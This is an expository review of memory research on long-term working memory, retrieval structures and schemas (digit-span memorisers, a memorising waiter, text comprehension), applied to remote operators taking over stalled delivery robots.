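# Long-term working memory and schemas in experts' rapid understanding of situations

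## Understanding a scene quickly and the limits of memory

Experts often understand a complicated scene faster than beginners do, and they resume sooner after an interruption. A chess master can glance at a position and see who stands better. An air traffic controller can turn away from the radar screen, answer a call and carry on. Psychologists have mostly treated this as a question about memory, because such scenes contain far more than anyone can keep in mind at once. One explanation is that experts store information in an unusual way while they work. In the best-known version, Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch's 1995 theory of long-term working memory (LTWM), skilled people store information in long-term memory during a task and retrieve it quickly through cues kept in short-term memory. Rival theories attribute the advantage mainly to patterns and general knowledge that experts built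 up over years of practice. The dispute has practical consequences wherever a person must take control of a machine that normally runs by itself.

The delivery robot is one such machine. Woowa Brothers, the company behind the South Korean food-delivery app Baemin, runs more than 20 of them around a store in Seoul's Gangnam District. Lee Kyung-min (2026) reports in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* that the robots cover 99.2 percent of their distance unaided. A remote operator handles the rest, and one operator can now oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three at the start.

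Suppose that one of these robots has halted on a narrow pavement beside a parked van. The operator has backed it up once and begun to steer it around the van when a second robot stops halfway over a crosswalk. That one cannot wait. Two minutes later the operator returns to the first robot's camera view and needs to know several things:

- the goal: the order has to reach the north entrance of an apartment block;
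- the steps already done: one reversal and half of a detour;
- the positions of objects: the van, its lowered ramp, a row of scooters and a kerb too high for the robot's wheels;
- the reason for the stop: the ramp lay across the robot's path;
- the likely next event: the driver will come back and raise the ramp, or a pedestrian will squeeze through the gap the robot is about to enter.

The camera supplies only part of this because it shows only where things are now. Completed steps leave little trace in the picture, whatever caused the stop may have driven away, and the next event has not happened yet.

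The operator needs what applied psychologists call situation awareness, which means knowing what is present in a changing scene, what it means for the task, and what is likely to happen next. Endsley (1995) set out these three levels as perception, comprehension and projection in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*. At Level 1, the operator sees a van, a ramp and a row of scooters. At Level 2, the operator understands that the ramp closes the direct route to the north entrance. At Level 3, the operator expects the driver to return and the route to open. An operator who stops at Level 1 can describe the scene accurately without knowing whether to steer or wait.

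Endsley named attention and working memory as critical limits on situation awareness, and proposed that people get around them by using goals and mental models, which are their understanding of how a system behaves. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, defended the concept but separated it from the choice and action that follow. This distinction matters for measurement because an operator may understand a scene perfectly and still respond badly.

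### Why a few items cannot hold the scene

The standard account of memory goes back to a model that Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin published in the late 1960s, which Finley (2025) reviews in *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*. Sensory memory keeps a raw copy of what the eyes and ears take in, which lasts a few hundred milliseconds for vision. Attention passes a fraction of this to short-term memory, which keeps it for about 15 to 20 seconds unless the person rehearses it. Long-term memory stores whatever lasts beyond that, and its capacity is practically unlimited.

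Working memory is the information a person can use immediately while thinking. Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch introduced the modern version in the 1970s to stress that people use this information, for example to reason and understand speech, as well as store it. Psychologists still disagree about how separate it is from long-term memory. Finley describes one view, that working memory is just the currently active part of long-term memory, but notes that evidence from brain imaging and behaviour counts against it. Nobody disputes that short-term capacity is small. George Miller put it at about seven items, and Nelson Cowan later lowered the figure to about four.

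Four items are too few to describe the stalled robot's situation, since the list above contains about ten separate facts even before anyone walks into view. Dealing with the second robot takes two minutes, which is several times longer than short-term memory lasts without rehearsal, and steering a robot off a crosswalk leaves the operator little attention to rehearse the position of a ramp somewhere else.

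A count of the items in a scene also leaves out the relations between them, such as which van a ramp belongs to or which robot a reversal happened to. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, argued that working memory is limited in how well it can hold these links. Participants in two experiments memorised lists of words and then had to recall one word chosen at random. Longer lists produced more errors, which were mostly other words from the same list and very rarely words from outside it. When Oberauer estimated memory for the words separately from memory for which word went where, only the second got worse as the lists grew. Word lists are very different from a street in Seoul, but if the finding carries over, an operator with 20 similar robots should seldom forget that there was a ramp somewhere, and should quite often associate it with the wrong robot.

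Working memory capacity is counted in chunks, which are familiar groups of elements that a person recognises and remembers as one unit. Because that familiarity comes from knowledge in long-term memory, an expert can hold more elements within the same limit. Someone who has watched a thousand deliveries may remember "van unloading across the pavement" as a single chunk that includes the van, the ramp and the absent driver, while a beginner has to remember all three separately.

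Long-term memory can hold far more than short-term memory, but its contents are hard to retrieve reliably during a task. Most people cannot memorise a dozen new facts in passing and count on recalling the right one two minutes later. To do so, they would need a retrieval cue, a piece of information that brings the stored memory back, at the right moment. According to long-term working memory (LTWM) theory, experts have solved this problem within their own field, partly through retrieval structures, which are practised sets of cues to which they attach new information as it arrives.

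How much an operator relies on each kind of memory probably varies from fact to fact. Wickens ties the distinction between long-term and working memory to how fast things change. The delivery address stays the same for the whole trip, so the operator can leave it in long-term memory or on the screen. A pedestrian's position goes out of date within a second or two, so stored information about it doesn't help. Finley counts notes and computers as external memory, and an operator's console could display the goal and a log of steps. But *Attune* (2026), a paper on the attention of robot operators, links poorly designed interfaces to high workload, misdirected attention and poor retention of information.

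### General knowledge and the scene at hand

"Knowing the situation" can mean having a schema or having a situation model, and theories of expertise are hard to follow unless the two are kept distinct. A schema is lasting general knowledge of how a type of situation is organised and usually unfolds. The operator's schema for vans that unload on pavements includes the knowledge that the driver is nearby and that the van leaves when the goods are out. A situation model is a person's temporary representation of the particular situation at hand, with this van, this ramp and a half-finished detour. The operator had the schema before the shift began and will keep it afterwards, but has no use for the situation model once the robot has moved on.

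*The role of event understanding in guiding attentional selection in real-world scenes* describes schemas as knowledge of which times, places, people, objects and actions tend to occur together in a type of event. In its theory of scene comprehension, what the viewer sees cues retrieval of a schema, and information from the schema then becomes part of the viewer's model of the current event. A viewer can therefore "know" that there is a driver without having seen one, but can also be wrong, because the driver may have left.

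People also use schemas to predict what will happen next. *Modeling human activity comprehension at human scale* gives the example of serving someone a cup of coffee. The server uses a schema to build a model of the current event, which lets them anticipate that the other person will reach for the cup. Once the cup has changed hands, that model is no longer useful and the server needs a new one. Researchers disagree about what triggers the switch. Some propose that people learn which states of the world belong together and update their model when they cross from one cluster into another, while others think a large, sudden change in the scene is enough. An operator who was looking at a different robot when the van drove off missed the change, and so returns with an outdated model of the scene.

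The most detailed accounts of what a situation model contains come from research on reading. *Situation models, mental simulations, and abstract concepts in discourse comprehension* summarises the event-indexing model, in which readers relate each new event to previous ones on five dimensions: time, space, the people and objects involved, cause, and goal. A new clause should be easier to process the more dimensions on which it overlaps with what is already in working memory. The simplest form of the model gives all five equal weight and adds up their effects. This is surely too simple for a street, where a wrong belief about position is more likely to cause a collision than a wrong belief about the time. But the dimensions closely match the operator's list. They may also explain why returning to a scene is hard even when nothing has moved. Place and objects still overlap with the old model,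 but the cause and the goal aren't visible, so the operator has to recover them from elsewhere.

### Returning to a scene and taking over an unseen one

The operator described so far had been following the first robot before leaving it. In many takeovers, when a person assumes control from an automated system, the operator lacks that advantage. Woowa Brothers' monitoring system used to require operators to watch every robot continuously. According to Lee Kyung-min's report, it now assigns them a specific task only when a robot needs intervention, and the company credits the change with improving its deliveries. A robot may therefore appear on the screen already stuck, in a street the operator has not looked at all day.

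Which kinds of memory can help an operator depends on whether they have seen the scene before. An operator who returns to a scene may have stored information about it, such as the reversal, the ramp or the plan to go around. An operator who takes over an unseen scene has no such information to retrieve, however skilled they are at retrieval. General knowledge can help in both cases. A schema for blocked pavements works as well on a strange street as on a familiar one, though it can only supply what is usually true. Experiments in which experts resume an interrupted task therefore cannot show, on their own, that experts would do equally well with a scene they had never seen.

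A small experiment suggests what general knowledge contributes. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnel systems. The robot would eventually get stuck, for example in a narrow passage or at a dead end, and each participant could step in once per run by marking a point on the map for it to drive to. The researchers had recorded the robot's movements in advance, so everyone saw the same scene until they stepped in. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than more experienced participants, who waited until closer to the point at which the robot actually failed. The researchers attributed this to familiarity with the robot's behaviour, which led people to give it time to free itself.

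Since everybody had followed the same scene from the start, a difference between the groups should come from what people brought with them. The evidence is thin, however, because only five participants counted as experienced, and the researchers assigned people to groups afterwards from their own accounts of their background. The statistical test also appears to treat each person's four runs as if they came from four different people, which overstates the evidence from the 27 participants. And the explanation fits only some of the data. The intermediate group, who knew something about AI and robotics but had never used this simulator, waited longer than the novices too. They cannot have been relying on long acquaintance with this particular robot, but perhaps a rough schema for how robots in general get stuck and unstuck was enough.

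### Robots that run on a learned policy

That possibility matters because robots are changing in a way that could make such schemas harder to form. A learned policy is a trained model that turns a robot's sensor readings, and often an instruction, into actions. Its behaviour comes from training, which adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model's outputs suit the task, rather than from rules written by engineers.

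*How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) describes a well-known example, Google's RT-2 from 2023. RT-2 received an instruction and a camera image and returned a short string of numbers specifying where the robot's gripper should go, at what angle, and how far it should open. After the arm moved a few inches, the model received a new image and repeated the process, sometimes dozens of times for one task. No line of code in this loop gives the reason for a movement. The robot training data came from people who had steered robots by remote control through more than 130,000 kitchen tasks.

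Pavement robots are changing in the same way. Rojas (2026) reports in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* that Serve Robotics, a large American operator, has replaced hand-coded navigation rules with a single learned policy that works from cameras and laser sensors. Supervisors had to intervene a third less often in the early rollout. With hand-coded rules, an engineer could look up which rule had stopped the robot. A learned policy is opaque when nobody can tell from its code why it acts as it does, or easily infer this from its behaviour, and behaviour can be badly misleading. Rojas also describes how one of Serve's robots repeatedly bumped into a man's mobility scooter in Los Angeles. To a bystander, the robot must have seemed to be failing to give way, but the company said that a system meant to predict pedestrians' intentions and yield to them had put it in the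 man's path.

An operator who takes over from a robot like that needs the fourth item on the list, the reason for the stop, and may have no way to see it. A person who had watched the same policy for a year might recognise the situation, much as a chess player recognises a position, unless the company had retrained the policy in the meantime. Whether this is realistic depends on what experts in older fields have stored in memory. If their speed comes mainly from memories of the scene in front of them, such memories will be of little help to an operator who has not been watching. Their speed may instead come from schemas, or from what Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon call templates, which are schemas with open slots that can take in new details quickly. In that case, the question is whether anyone can build such knowledge about a policy that is hard to inspect and keeps changing.

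## Retrieval structures: how trained memorisers store and find information

Some of the best evidence that people can use long-term memory as a fast working store comes from the digit-span test, which involves no situation to understand. An experimenter reads out random digits at one per second, and the participant repeats them in order. Most adults manage about seven. The list is new to every participant, so if someone remembers 80 digits, researchers can look for the explanation in what that person does with each digit as they hear it.

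Chase and Ericsson (1980), in *Skilled Memory*, followed one undergraduate, SF, through more than 250 hours of practice at recalling digit lists. His memory and test scores were average. A correct answer made the next list one digit longer, an error made it one digit shorter, and between lists he reported what he had been thinking. For four days he repeated the digits to himself, as nearly everyone does. On the fourth he explained at length that he could go no further. Ericsson recalls in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* that SF put his limit at eight or nine digits. The next day his span jumped, and for the first time he mentioned a trick. A serious long-distance runner, he had begun to treat groups of digits as race times. Over 25 months his span rose from 7 digits to about 80.

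The researchers then taught SF's method to another long-distance runner, Dario Donatelli, known in the literature as DD. After about 75 hours, he was slightly ahead of SF at the same stage. He raised his span from 8 digits to 104 over about 800 hours, according to Yoon, Ericsson and Donatelli (2018), in *Effects of 30 Years of Disuse on Exceptional Memory Performance*.

Chase and Ericsson's explanation, skilled memory theory, has three principles. Experts encode new information using knowledge they already have, as SF did with race times. They attach it to a retrieval structure, whose cues they can go through later. With practice, they store and retrieve information so quickly that they can use long-term memory for tasks where other people depend on short-term memory.

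### One list from start to finish

Suppose SF is about to hear the digits 3492573289641820715. The list is invented, but the groups and codes follow his own rules. Before he hears the first digit, he has already decided to divide the list into two groups of four, two groups of three, and a remainder.

| Digits | What SF makes of them | Where he attaches them |
|---|---|---|
| 3492 | a mile in 3:49.2, close to the world record | first of the four-digit groups |
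| 5732 | ten miles in 57:32 | second of the four-digit groups |
| 896 | a very old man, aged 89.6 | first of the three-digit groups |
| 418 | a mile in 4:18 | second of the three-digit groups |
| 20715 | nothing; he repeats the sounds | nowhere; he keeps them in short-term memory |

The first two digits of 3492 narrow it to a few races, and the 9 puts it near the record for the mile. He can't read 896 as a time, because 8:96 isn't a valid time, so he codes it as an age. When Chase and Ericsson stopped him at random moments, they found he was still coding one group while hearing the next, about four to seven seconds behind the voice reading the digits. His short-term memory held only the last few digits, the group before them and its code.

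To recall the digits, he regenerates the locations in order. The location "first of the four-digit groups" reminds him of the near-record mile, which reminds him of 3492. He can always work out which location comes next, so he never has to keep all the codes in mind.

Longer lists need more levels of grouping. SF could keep only three or four groups in order, so he combined groups into supergroups and later combined the supergroups as well. By the time he reached 80 digits, he was using 22 groups. His progress had stalled twice before that, each time when he had more groups than one level could hold, and it resumed after he added another level.

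Describing a four-digit number as a race time isn't enough to recover all four digits. Ericsson (1988), in *Skilled Memory and Expertise*, describes a test in which nine runners put 40 four-digit numbers into words as race times and later tried to recover the numbers from their own descriptions. The elite runners did better than the recreational ones on the first two digits, but neither group did reliably better than guessing on the last two. Memorisers must therefore encode something more, and the reports of NB, a short-distance runner who reached a span of just over 20 digits, suggest that this includes repeated digits and links between neighbouring numbers. She noticed the repeated 2 in 2942, for example, and when 9023 and 9535 came one after the other, she coded both as times for 660 yards and noted that the second was slower.

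### Testing the account on SF

People's reports of their own thinking can be wrong, so Chase and Ericsson tested SF's account of his method by changing the lists. They first gave him lists with no race times or easy patterns, and his span fell by 20 percent under the usual procedure. In the session's opening run, in which the lists grew from five digits until he made a mistake, his span dropped almost to his level as a beginner. He limited the loss by converting some digits into times anyway, for instance by turning 564 into a mile in 6:04 and remembering the change. A few days later they gave him lists made up entirely of race times, and his span rose from 15.3 digits to 19.5. Each result came from a single session with one man, but the researchers had built the lists from their model of his codes, and both results matched its predictions.

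Short-term memory can't explain the results of two other tests. In one, he recited the alphabet as fast as he could for 20 seconds between hearing a list and recalling it. He should have lost anything he was holding by repetition, but he lost little except the last group, which he hadn't coded. In the other, he could recall more than 90 percent of the 200 to 300 digits he had heard in a day's session. There is also no sign that his short-term memory had grown, since after three months of practice he could still repeat only about six consonants.

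A smaller distraction, repeating a spoken letter in the one-second gap between groups of digits, did far more harm and cut SF's span by 35 percent. Chase and Ericsson proposed that he normally held incoming digits in short-term memory, as sounds, while he was still coding the previous group, and that repeating the letter disrupted this. Digits he had already stored were fairly safe from interruption, unlike those he was still storing.

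The best evidence for the retrieval structure comes from another participant, who lacked one. She invented dates and times of day for her digits, so that 9365342 became 3 September 1965 at 3:42 p.m. Her codes were as distinctive as SF's, and for a while she improved as fast as he had. But she decided how to group the digits as they came, without a plan, and she was stuck at about 18 digits for weeks. She also lost interest and eventually quit, which makes her a weak comparison on her own. The comparison is stronger because SF had stalled at about the same length before he began to arrange his groups in levels.

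Chase and Ericsson also measured how quickly SF could move around a memorised list of 30 digits. He took 1.2 seconds to point to the location of a group he was shown, but almost 7 seconds to name the group at a given location. Naming the next group took 4.4 seconds when it was in the same supergroup and 10.1 seconds when it was in the next supergroup, which supports the idea of a hierarchy. But seven seconds is slow for a memory that is supposed to stand in for short-term memory. This test matters more for practical work than recitation does, because an operator who returns to a stalled robot wants one particular fact, such as the reason for the stop, rather than a list in order.

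SF took these tests roughly halfway through his practice, and he kept getting faster afterwards. His codes and retrieval structure were essentially complete after 100 hours, but his span kept rising for another 150 hours. When he could call up the digits by pressing a button, he paused between groups, and over two years these pauses shrank until some were shorter than a second. Ericsson estimates that DD could eventually move to a neighbouring group about as fast.

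Presentation speed has limited recall in most such studies, because memorisers need more time for each group as lists get longer. At three digits per second, SF's span fell to eight or nine digits and stayed there for a year and a half. This limit is not necessarily fixed. *Memory skills mediating superior memory in a world-class memorist* examines Feng Wang, who won a world championship by recalling 300 digits heard at one per second and recalled 200 in the laboratory.

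### When one list gets in the way of the next

A memoriser reuses the same locations for every list. If the next list begins 4131, which SF would remember as a mile run in 4:13.1, "first of the four-digit groups" is now attached to two different mile times, and he may give the old one. Psychologists call this proactive interference, in which earlier learning disturbs memory for what came later. SF did sometimes give a group that had been in the same position in the previous list, and both he and DD became less likely to recall a list perfectly as a session went on.

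The small size of the damage needs explaining. Even late in a session, both men made only a few errors per list. In a harsher test, DD heard two lists of equal length and had to recall the second before the first. His errors ranged from almost none to 30 percent.

Chase and Ericsson considered whether a new group overwrites the old one, carries some mark of being the latest, or simply has the stronger link to the location. They admitted that they had no hard evidence. Literal overwriting seems unlikely, because at the end of a session both men could still produce groups from lists whose locations they had since used again. They found those groups by another route. As Richman, Staszewski and Simon (1995), in *Simulation of Expert Memory Using EPAM IV*, report, DD recalled a session's digits according to the meanings he had given them, and ignored the order in which he had heard them. (Their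 paper also presents a computer model of DD, which belongs to the dispute over schemas.)

This suggests that the link between a group and its location is what fades. Hambrick (1998), summarising a later paper by Chase and Ericsson, reports that the groups that had given SF and DD most trouble during a trial were the ones they recalled best after the session. Chase and Ericsson concluded that the digits had been in memory all along and that only the link from the location had failed. Perhaps, though, the two men had simply worked harder on those groups.

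According to Delaney (2018), in *The Role of Long-Term Working Memory and Template Theory in Contemporary Expertise*, a location is only one of several cues, and the memoriser needs a combination of them to pick out the right memory. The location "first of the four-digit groups" fits the start of every list that day. Recency favours the latest list, and meaning separates a near-record mile from an ordinary one. If two groups have similar meanings, the memoriser has to store the difference between them. Hambrick gives the example of 4054 and 4062, which both count as good college times. SF dealt with such pairs by noting which was faster.

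An operator who deals with one blocked pavement after another would face the same problem, because the cue "the reason for the stop" would bring several robots to mind. Recency would help less than it helps a memoriser, who nearly always wants the latest list. The operator may need to recall the robot before last.

### The waiter and the memorist

SF acquired an unusual skill, digit span, in a laboratory, whereas a waiter known as JC developed his memory skill at work, where he could remember up to 20 complete dinner orders without writing anything down. Ericsson and Polson studied him for two years. In their version of the task, cards with pictures of faces represented the customers at a table of three, five or eight. Each customer ordered one of eight meat dishes, one of five degrees of cooking, one of five salad dressings and one of three starches, which allowed 600 possible orders. JC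 studied the orders much faster than students did, and faster than other waiters who regularly memorised orders for small tables. Only the other waiters came close to his low error rate.

JC took each order apart as he heard it and filed the pieces by category, clockwise round the table:

- for dressings he used initials, so that blue cheese, oil and vinegar, oil and vinegar, and Thousand Island became "boot";
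- for starches he remembered a pattern, such as the same at both ends and another in the middle;
- for cooking he pictured a line that rose and fell from rare to well done;
- for the meat dishes he mostly linked the dish to the person's position.

At a table of eight he made two groups of four. When Ericsson and Polson had the customers order in random sequence instead of clockwise, he was just as accurate. He slowed down only at tables of eight, where he had to keep track of two partly filled groups until one was complete. His memory locations therefore had to be ready in advance, but he could fill them in any order.

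The researchers then tested JC with material other than food. In one experiment, they replaced meat dishes with animals, degrees of cooking with time intervals, dressings with flowers whose names began with different letters, and starches with metals. After two or three sessions, JC remembered these almost as well as food orders. In another experiment, they chose material that prevented him from using his codes, and his performance fell sharply. In at least one condition, he went back to recalling items in the order he had heard them.

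Of the methods described here, JC's is the closest to what a robot operator might use. Robots could take the place of seats, and the goal, the completed steps and the reason for the stop could replace the dressings and starches. But JC's orders did not change while he attended to other tables, and each category had only three to eight known options, whereas the reasons a robot might stop are not limited to a known list.

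Rajan Mahadevan, who memorised many thousands of digits of pi, is harder to explain with the theory. In *Rajan*, Thompson, Frieman and colleagues (1991) found that he used a retrieval structure and got faster with practice, as the theory predicts. But he seemed to encode digits differently, through a modified form of paired-associate learning, in which people learn to link one item directly to another. Two years later, Thompson and others proposed that he was born with an unusually large memory for digits and letters.

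*Uncovering the structure of a memorist's superior 'basic' memory capacity* (2004) reproduced the results behind that proposal but traced Rajan's memory for digits to techniques he had learned during nearly a thousand hours of practice. The same research included a test with ten arbitrary symbols, such as @ and #. Delaney recounts that Rajan adapted his existing skill by translating each symbol into a digit. He was too slow at first for the skill to help and had to practise the recoding, but after eight sessions he reached a span of 26 symbols.

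Eight sessions is very little compared with SF's two years. Rajan needed only a quick way to apply his existing memory skill to new material. The result fits learned technique better than a general gift for remembering any kind of item, although it can't explain why he took to the technique so well.

### What the skill requires

A retrieval structure has to be ready before the material arrives. According to Ericsson, the memoriser must know exactly which sequence of cues to use before the first digit appears. SF and DD could adapt to new layouts, and they quickly memorised square blocks of digits that looked nothing like their usual lists, but they could see the layout before they began. Chase and Ericsson concluded more broadly that skilled memory works only where people can anticipate what they will need to retrieve. An operator who leaves a robot for two minutes can anticipate much of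 this, but one who takes over an unseen scene has had no chance to.

The skill also takes long practice and applies to little else. Practising with digits did not improve SF's memory for consonants, and the skill can be even narrower than that. Hu, Ericsson and colleagues, in *Superior Self-Paced Memorization of Digits in Spite of a Normal Digit Span*, tested Chao Lu, who set a world record by reciting 67,890 decimals of pi. He memorised digits exceptionally well at his own pace, but at the fixed pace of a digit-span test he was no better than anyone else. Skills also fade without use. When Yoon and colleagues tested Donatelli again after about 30 years with almost no practice, his span was 10 digits on the first day. Three days later it had recovered to 19, which suggests he had kept some of the method, but this was still far below his earlier 104.

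Gobet (2000), in *Some Shortcomings of Long-Term Working Memory*, accepts the evidence from SF and DD but limits what it can explain. He argues that people develop general-purpose retrieval structures like theirs only when they deliberately set out to improve their memory. Most experts never do this; pilots learn to fly and chess players learn to win, and their good memory is a by-product.

Memory trained for its own sake can also be useless for anything else. Delaney describes a woman with no experience of chess who learned in 50 hours to memorise chess positions. She could reconstruct the positions, but what she had stored did not help her play the game. To choose a move, a player has to store a position in terms of threats and plans. Ericsson and Kintsch designed the theory of LTWM to extend skilled memory to that kind of understanding.

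## Long-term working memory: storing the results of understanding

SF listened to digits to repeat them, whereas readers and air traffic controllers remember things only because their task requires it, and nobody tells them in advance which things they will need. In 1995, Ericsson and Kintsch proposed that such people do something close to what SF did. According to Hambrick's summary of the paper, they started from two puzzles. First, experts seem to work with far more information than laboratory tests of working memory would allow. Second, people can break off a skilled activity and resume it later without much harm, which is odd if working memory is only temporary.

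Most theorists had ruled out long-term memory for working storage because they thought it was too slow and unreliable. Delaney traces this view to the materials in their experiments, which were mostly single items or unrelated pairs. A 1980 textbook described a study in which people forgot half of a list of pairs within 48 seconds. Ericsson and Kintsch did not dispute such results, but they denied that the results apply to people who handle meaningful material in a field they know well. In their theory, LTWM is ordinary long-term memory plus learned skills for storing and retrieving information.

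### From a finished thought to a stored one

The theory treats skilled thinking as a sequence of stable states, each the end product of some processing. Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues (1990), in *Sentence Memory*, analysed a story about a man called Nick, who decides to go to the movies and looks at the newspaper to find out what is playing. If Ericsson and Kintsch are right, a skilled reader of the part about the newspaper goes through four steps:

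1. Processing produces a stable result. Halfway through the sentence, the reader doesn't yet know what Nick wants with a newspaper. By the end, it is clear that he is choosing a film. This result depends on the words on the page, on what the reader knows about cinemas, and on what the reader had understood up to that point.
2. The reader stores the result in long-term memory, with links to what they already know about Nick's evening.
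3. A cue, such as "Nick" or "the film", stays in short-term memory while the reader moves on.
4. When a later sentence depends on the stored result, the cue brings it back.

The older view holds that a reader's intermediate states are only temporarily active, so a long enough interruption should destroy them. If the reader has instead stored them in long-term memory, they should survive, and the reader should be able to continue after seeing the right cue again. Experiments test this prediction by interrupting people as they read.

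McNamara and Kintsch, in *Working Memory in Text Comprehension*, draw on earlier experiments to put the last step at about 400 milliseconds when the cue is already in short-term memory. Without a cue, or a connected structure that the cue leads to, the reader has to search deliberately or construct a cue, which takes longer and may fail. That may be why SF was so slow to name a group of digits from its location. The 400 milliseconds covers only one retrieval under good conditions, and recovering a whole scene will usually take several.

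Ericsson and Delaney (2012), in *Long-Term Working Memory as an Alternative to Capacity Models of Working Memory*, define working memory by its function of giving people efficient access to the information they need for a task. They set no fixed limit on how much an expert can keep accessible through long-term working memory, but people are still limited in how quickly they can store information and how reliably they can retrieve it. Short-term memory is no larger on this account, and it has to hold both the retrieval cues and whatever the person is working on at that moment.

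### Two ways to store a result

Ericsson and Kintsch describe two ways to store information in LTWM. A person can attach it to a retrieval structure, as SF did when he linked a race time to "first of the four-digit groups". Or they can associate it with other items and with patterns and schemas they already know, forming a larger, meaningful whole. SF used both methods. Other tasks rely mainly on one or the other, depending on how long the person will need the information.

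Experts at the mental abacus calculate by picturing the beads of an abacus. They need each intermediate number only until the next step replaces it, so it is enough to link the number to its place on the imagined abacus. They should therefore remember few of the numbers afterwards, and Hambrick reports that research supports this. The waiter JC, by contrast, had to keep similar orders apart until he had delivered them, and customers sometimes changed their minds. His codes for each category linked the items to one another, and at the end of a session he could recall the whole day's orders almost without error.

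The theory can explain both good and poor memory after the task, so it would be hard to refute if researchers chose the route after seeing the result. In these two cases they can predict the route from the task, because a mental calculator clearly has no further use for an old subtotal. How long each fact will matter is much less obvious in a task such as supervising robots.

Ericsson and Kintsch held that a retrieval structure consists only of cues, and they rejected the idea that it resembles a row of empty boxes.

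Experts also encode information with later use in mind. Oulasvirta and Saariluoma (2006), in *Surviving task interruptions*, explain that people who know a task well can foresee what they will need to retrieve and index it accordingly. They also neglect details they won't need. Delaney gives an example from physics, where a novice notes that a problem has a pulley, while an expert classes it as a problem about forces. The expert's category is more useful because it leads to a method of solution.

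A fact may serve several purposes, so experts often store it in more than one way. An operator who stores the van's lowered ramp as an obstacle will remember to steer around it. If they also store it as a reason for the stop, they may remember that the driver will eventually raise it and that waiting is an option.

People are unlikely to learn any of this unless the task forces them to remember. Oulasvirta and Saariluoma point out that a graphical interface, which keeps the relevant information in view, requires users to remember less than one in which they type commands. Chess players have to rely on memory even though all the pieces are visible, because they must imagine positions that are not yet on the board. A console that displayed every robot's goal and completed steps would save its operators a lot of effort, but it might also give them little practice at remembering what it does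 not show, such as why they chose one detour over another.

### What readers keep of a text

Ericsson and Kintsch developed their theory in most detail for reading. In *The Role of Long-term Working Memory in Text Comprehension*, Kintsch, Patel and Ericsson treat reading as a kind of expert performance, which makes most adults experts at everyday texts. Reading is also useful for studying what people store, since researchers know every word the person read.

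A reader can remember a text at three levels. The surface level is the exact wording. The textbase is the meaning the text states, whatever words express it. *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production* (Kintsch and van Dijk, 1978) had already described how readers build the textbase in cycles, because working memory is too small for the whole text, and how they reduce it to a gist, or macrostructure. The third level is the situation model, which represents Nick's evening itself, including things the text never mentions.

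Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues separated the levels with an experiment by their colleague Susan Zimny. She wrote 18 stories of 150 to 200 words about familiar routines such as going to the movies. People read the stories and then judged whether they had seen certain test sentences before. One group took the test immediately, and others after 40 minutes, two days or four days. The table shows example sentences from the researchers' computer simulation of the results. The last column gives the simulation's measure of how familiar each sentence should seem immediately after reading.

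| Test sentence | What it shares with the story | Simulated familiarity |
|---|---|---|
| He looked at the newspaper | wording, stated meaning and situation | 347 |
| Nick studied the newspaper | stated meaning and situation | 300 |
| Nick wanted to see a film | situation only | 256 |
| Nick went swimming | little more than Nick's name | 153 |

If people accept an original sentence more readily than a paraphrase, they must remember something about the wording. If they accept a paraphrase more readily than a plausible inference, they must remember what the text stated. The researchers measured the situation model by testing whether people accepted inferences more readily than new sentences that fit the topic but did not follow from the story.

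Memory for wording showed up only in the immediate test. Memory for the stated meaning was strong at first and faded over the four days, though some remained. Memory for the situation stayed high throughout. The researchers warned against generalizing from this pattern, because in other settings people often remember exact wording and sometimes forget the situation. How fast each level fades depends on the task and the material.

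The familiar routines in Zimny's stories raise a further doubt. Zimny chose them because for most texts nobody can predict which situation model a reader will build. But someone who remembered only that Nick had gone to the movies could still infer that he had wanted to see a film. Part of what lasted four days may therefore have been a schema that readers already had, with just enough memory of the story to select the right one.

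The simulation shows how links between ideas could produce such results. It breaks the two sentences about Nick and the newspaper into 38 elements, including words, phrases, stated ideas and parts of the situation. A matrix *C* lists how strongly each element is connected to every other, and a vector *A* lists each element's activity, which starts at 1/38. The program multiplies *A* by *C*, rescales the result so that it totals 1, and repeats this until the values settle, which took seven rounds. Activity collects in the elements with the most and strongest connections. The program then adds any new elements from a test sentence, lets activity spread again, and calculates the sentence's familiarity as *T · A*, the total activity of its elements.

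The levels differ in how far their connections reach. Elements of the wording and of the stated meaning connect only to their immediate neighbours, with a strength of 3. Elements of the situation model connect to others up to three steps away, with strengths of 3, 2 and 1. When the researchers gave the situation model only short-range connections, the simulation no longer fitted the data. The situation may be easy to recover because its dense connections offer many ways to reach any one element. But the simulation cannot explain why it lasts, because the researchers simulated forgetting by weakening the other two levels and leaving the situation model intact.

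The situation model also takes time to use. In a second experiment, Kintsch and colleagues compared people with different amounts of background knowledge. Novices judged test sentences quickly, from the wording and the stated meaning. Experts also drew successfully on their situation model, but took longer.

McNamara and Kintsch connect this to LTWM by proposing that understanding a text creates the retrieval structure. A coherent text keeps repeating or referring back to earlier material, and each repetition serves as a cue to the network the reader has built. They conclude that readers can reach any part of the earlier text in a single retrieval. The 1995 paper was more cautious, claiming direct access only to recent information and to ideas central to the text, and citing evidence that people recognise central statements faster than superfluous ones. Bellissens and Denhière (2004), in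 *Retrieval Structure Construction During Reading*, also start from the hypothesis that readers use the macrostructure as their retrieval structure. Gobet objects that a structure a reader builds within seconds is very different from the stable one that SF took months to develop.

### Telling a new value from an old one

The facts about Nick's evening will not change, but an air traffic scene changes all the time, so a lasting memory of it can become a liability. Suppose a controller tells a pilot to descend to 7,000 feet and a minute later changes the instruction to 9,000. "The altitude for this flight" is now a cue to two numbers, and recalling the wrong one could cause a collision.

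Ericsson and Kintsch propose two ways to tell the old and new values apart, which match the two routes into LTWM. One is recency, which favours the newer number as it did SF's latest list. It requires no extra work and suits values that change often, like those on the mental abacus. The other is elaboration. The controller links the new altitude to something that distinguishes it from the old one, such as the reason for the change. For example, a controller who remembers the new altitude of 9,000 as "above the departing flight" can rule out the old altitude of 7,000 because it does not fit that description.

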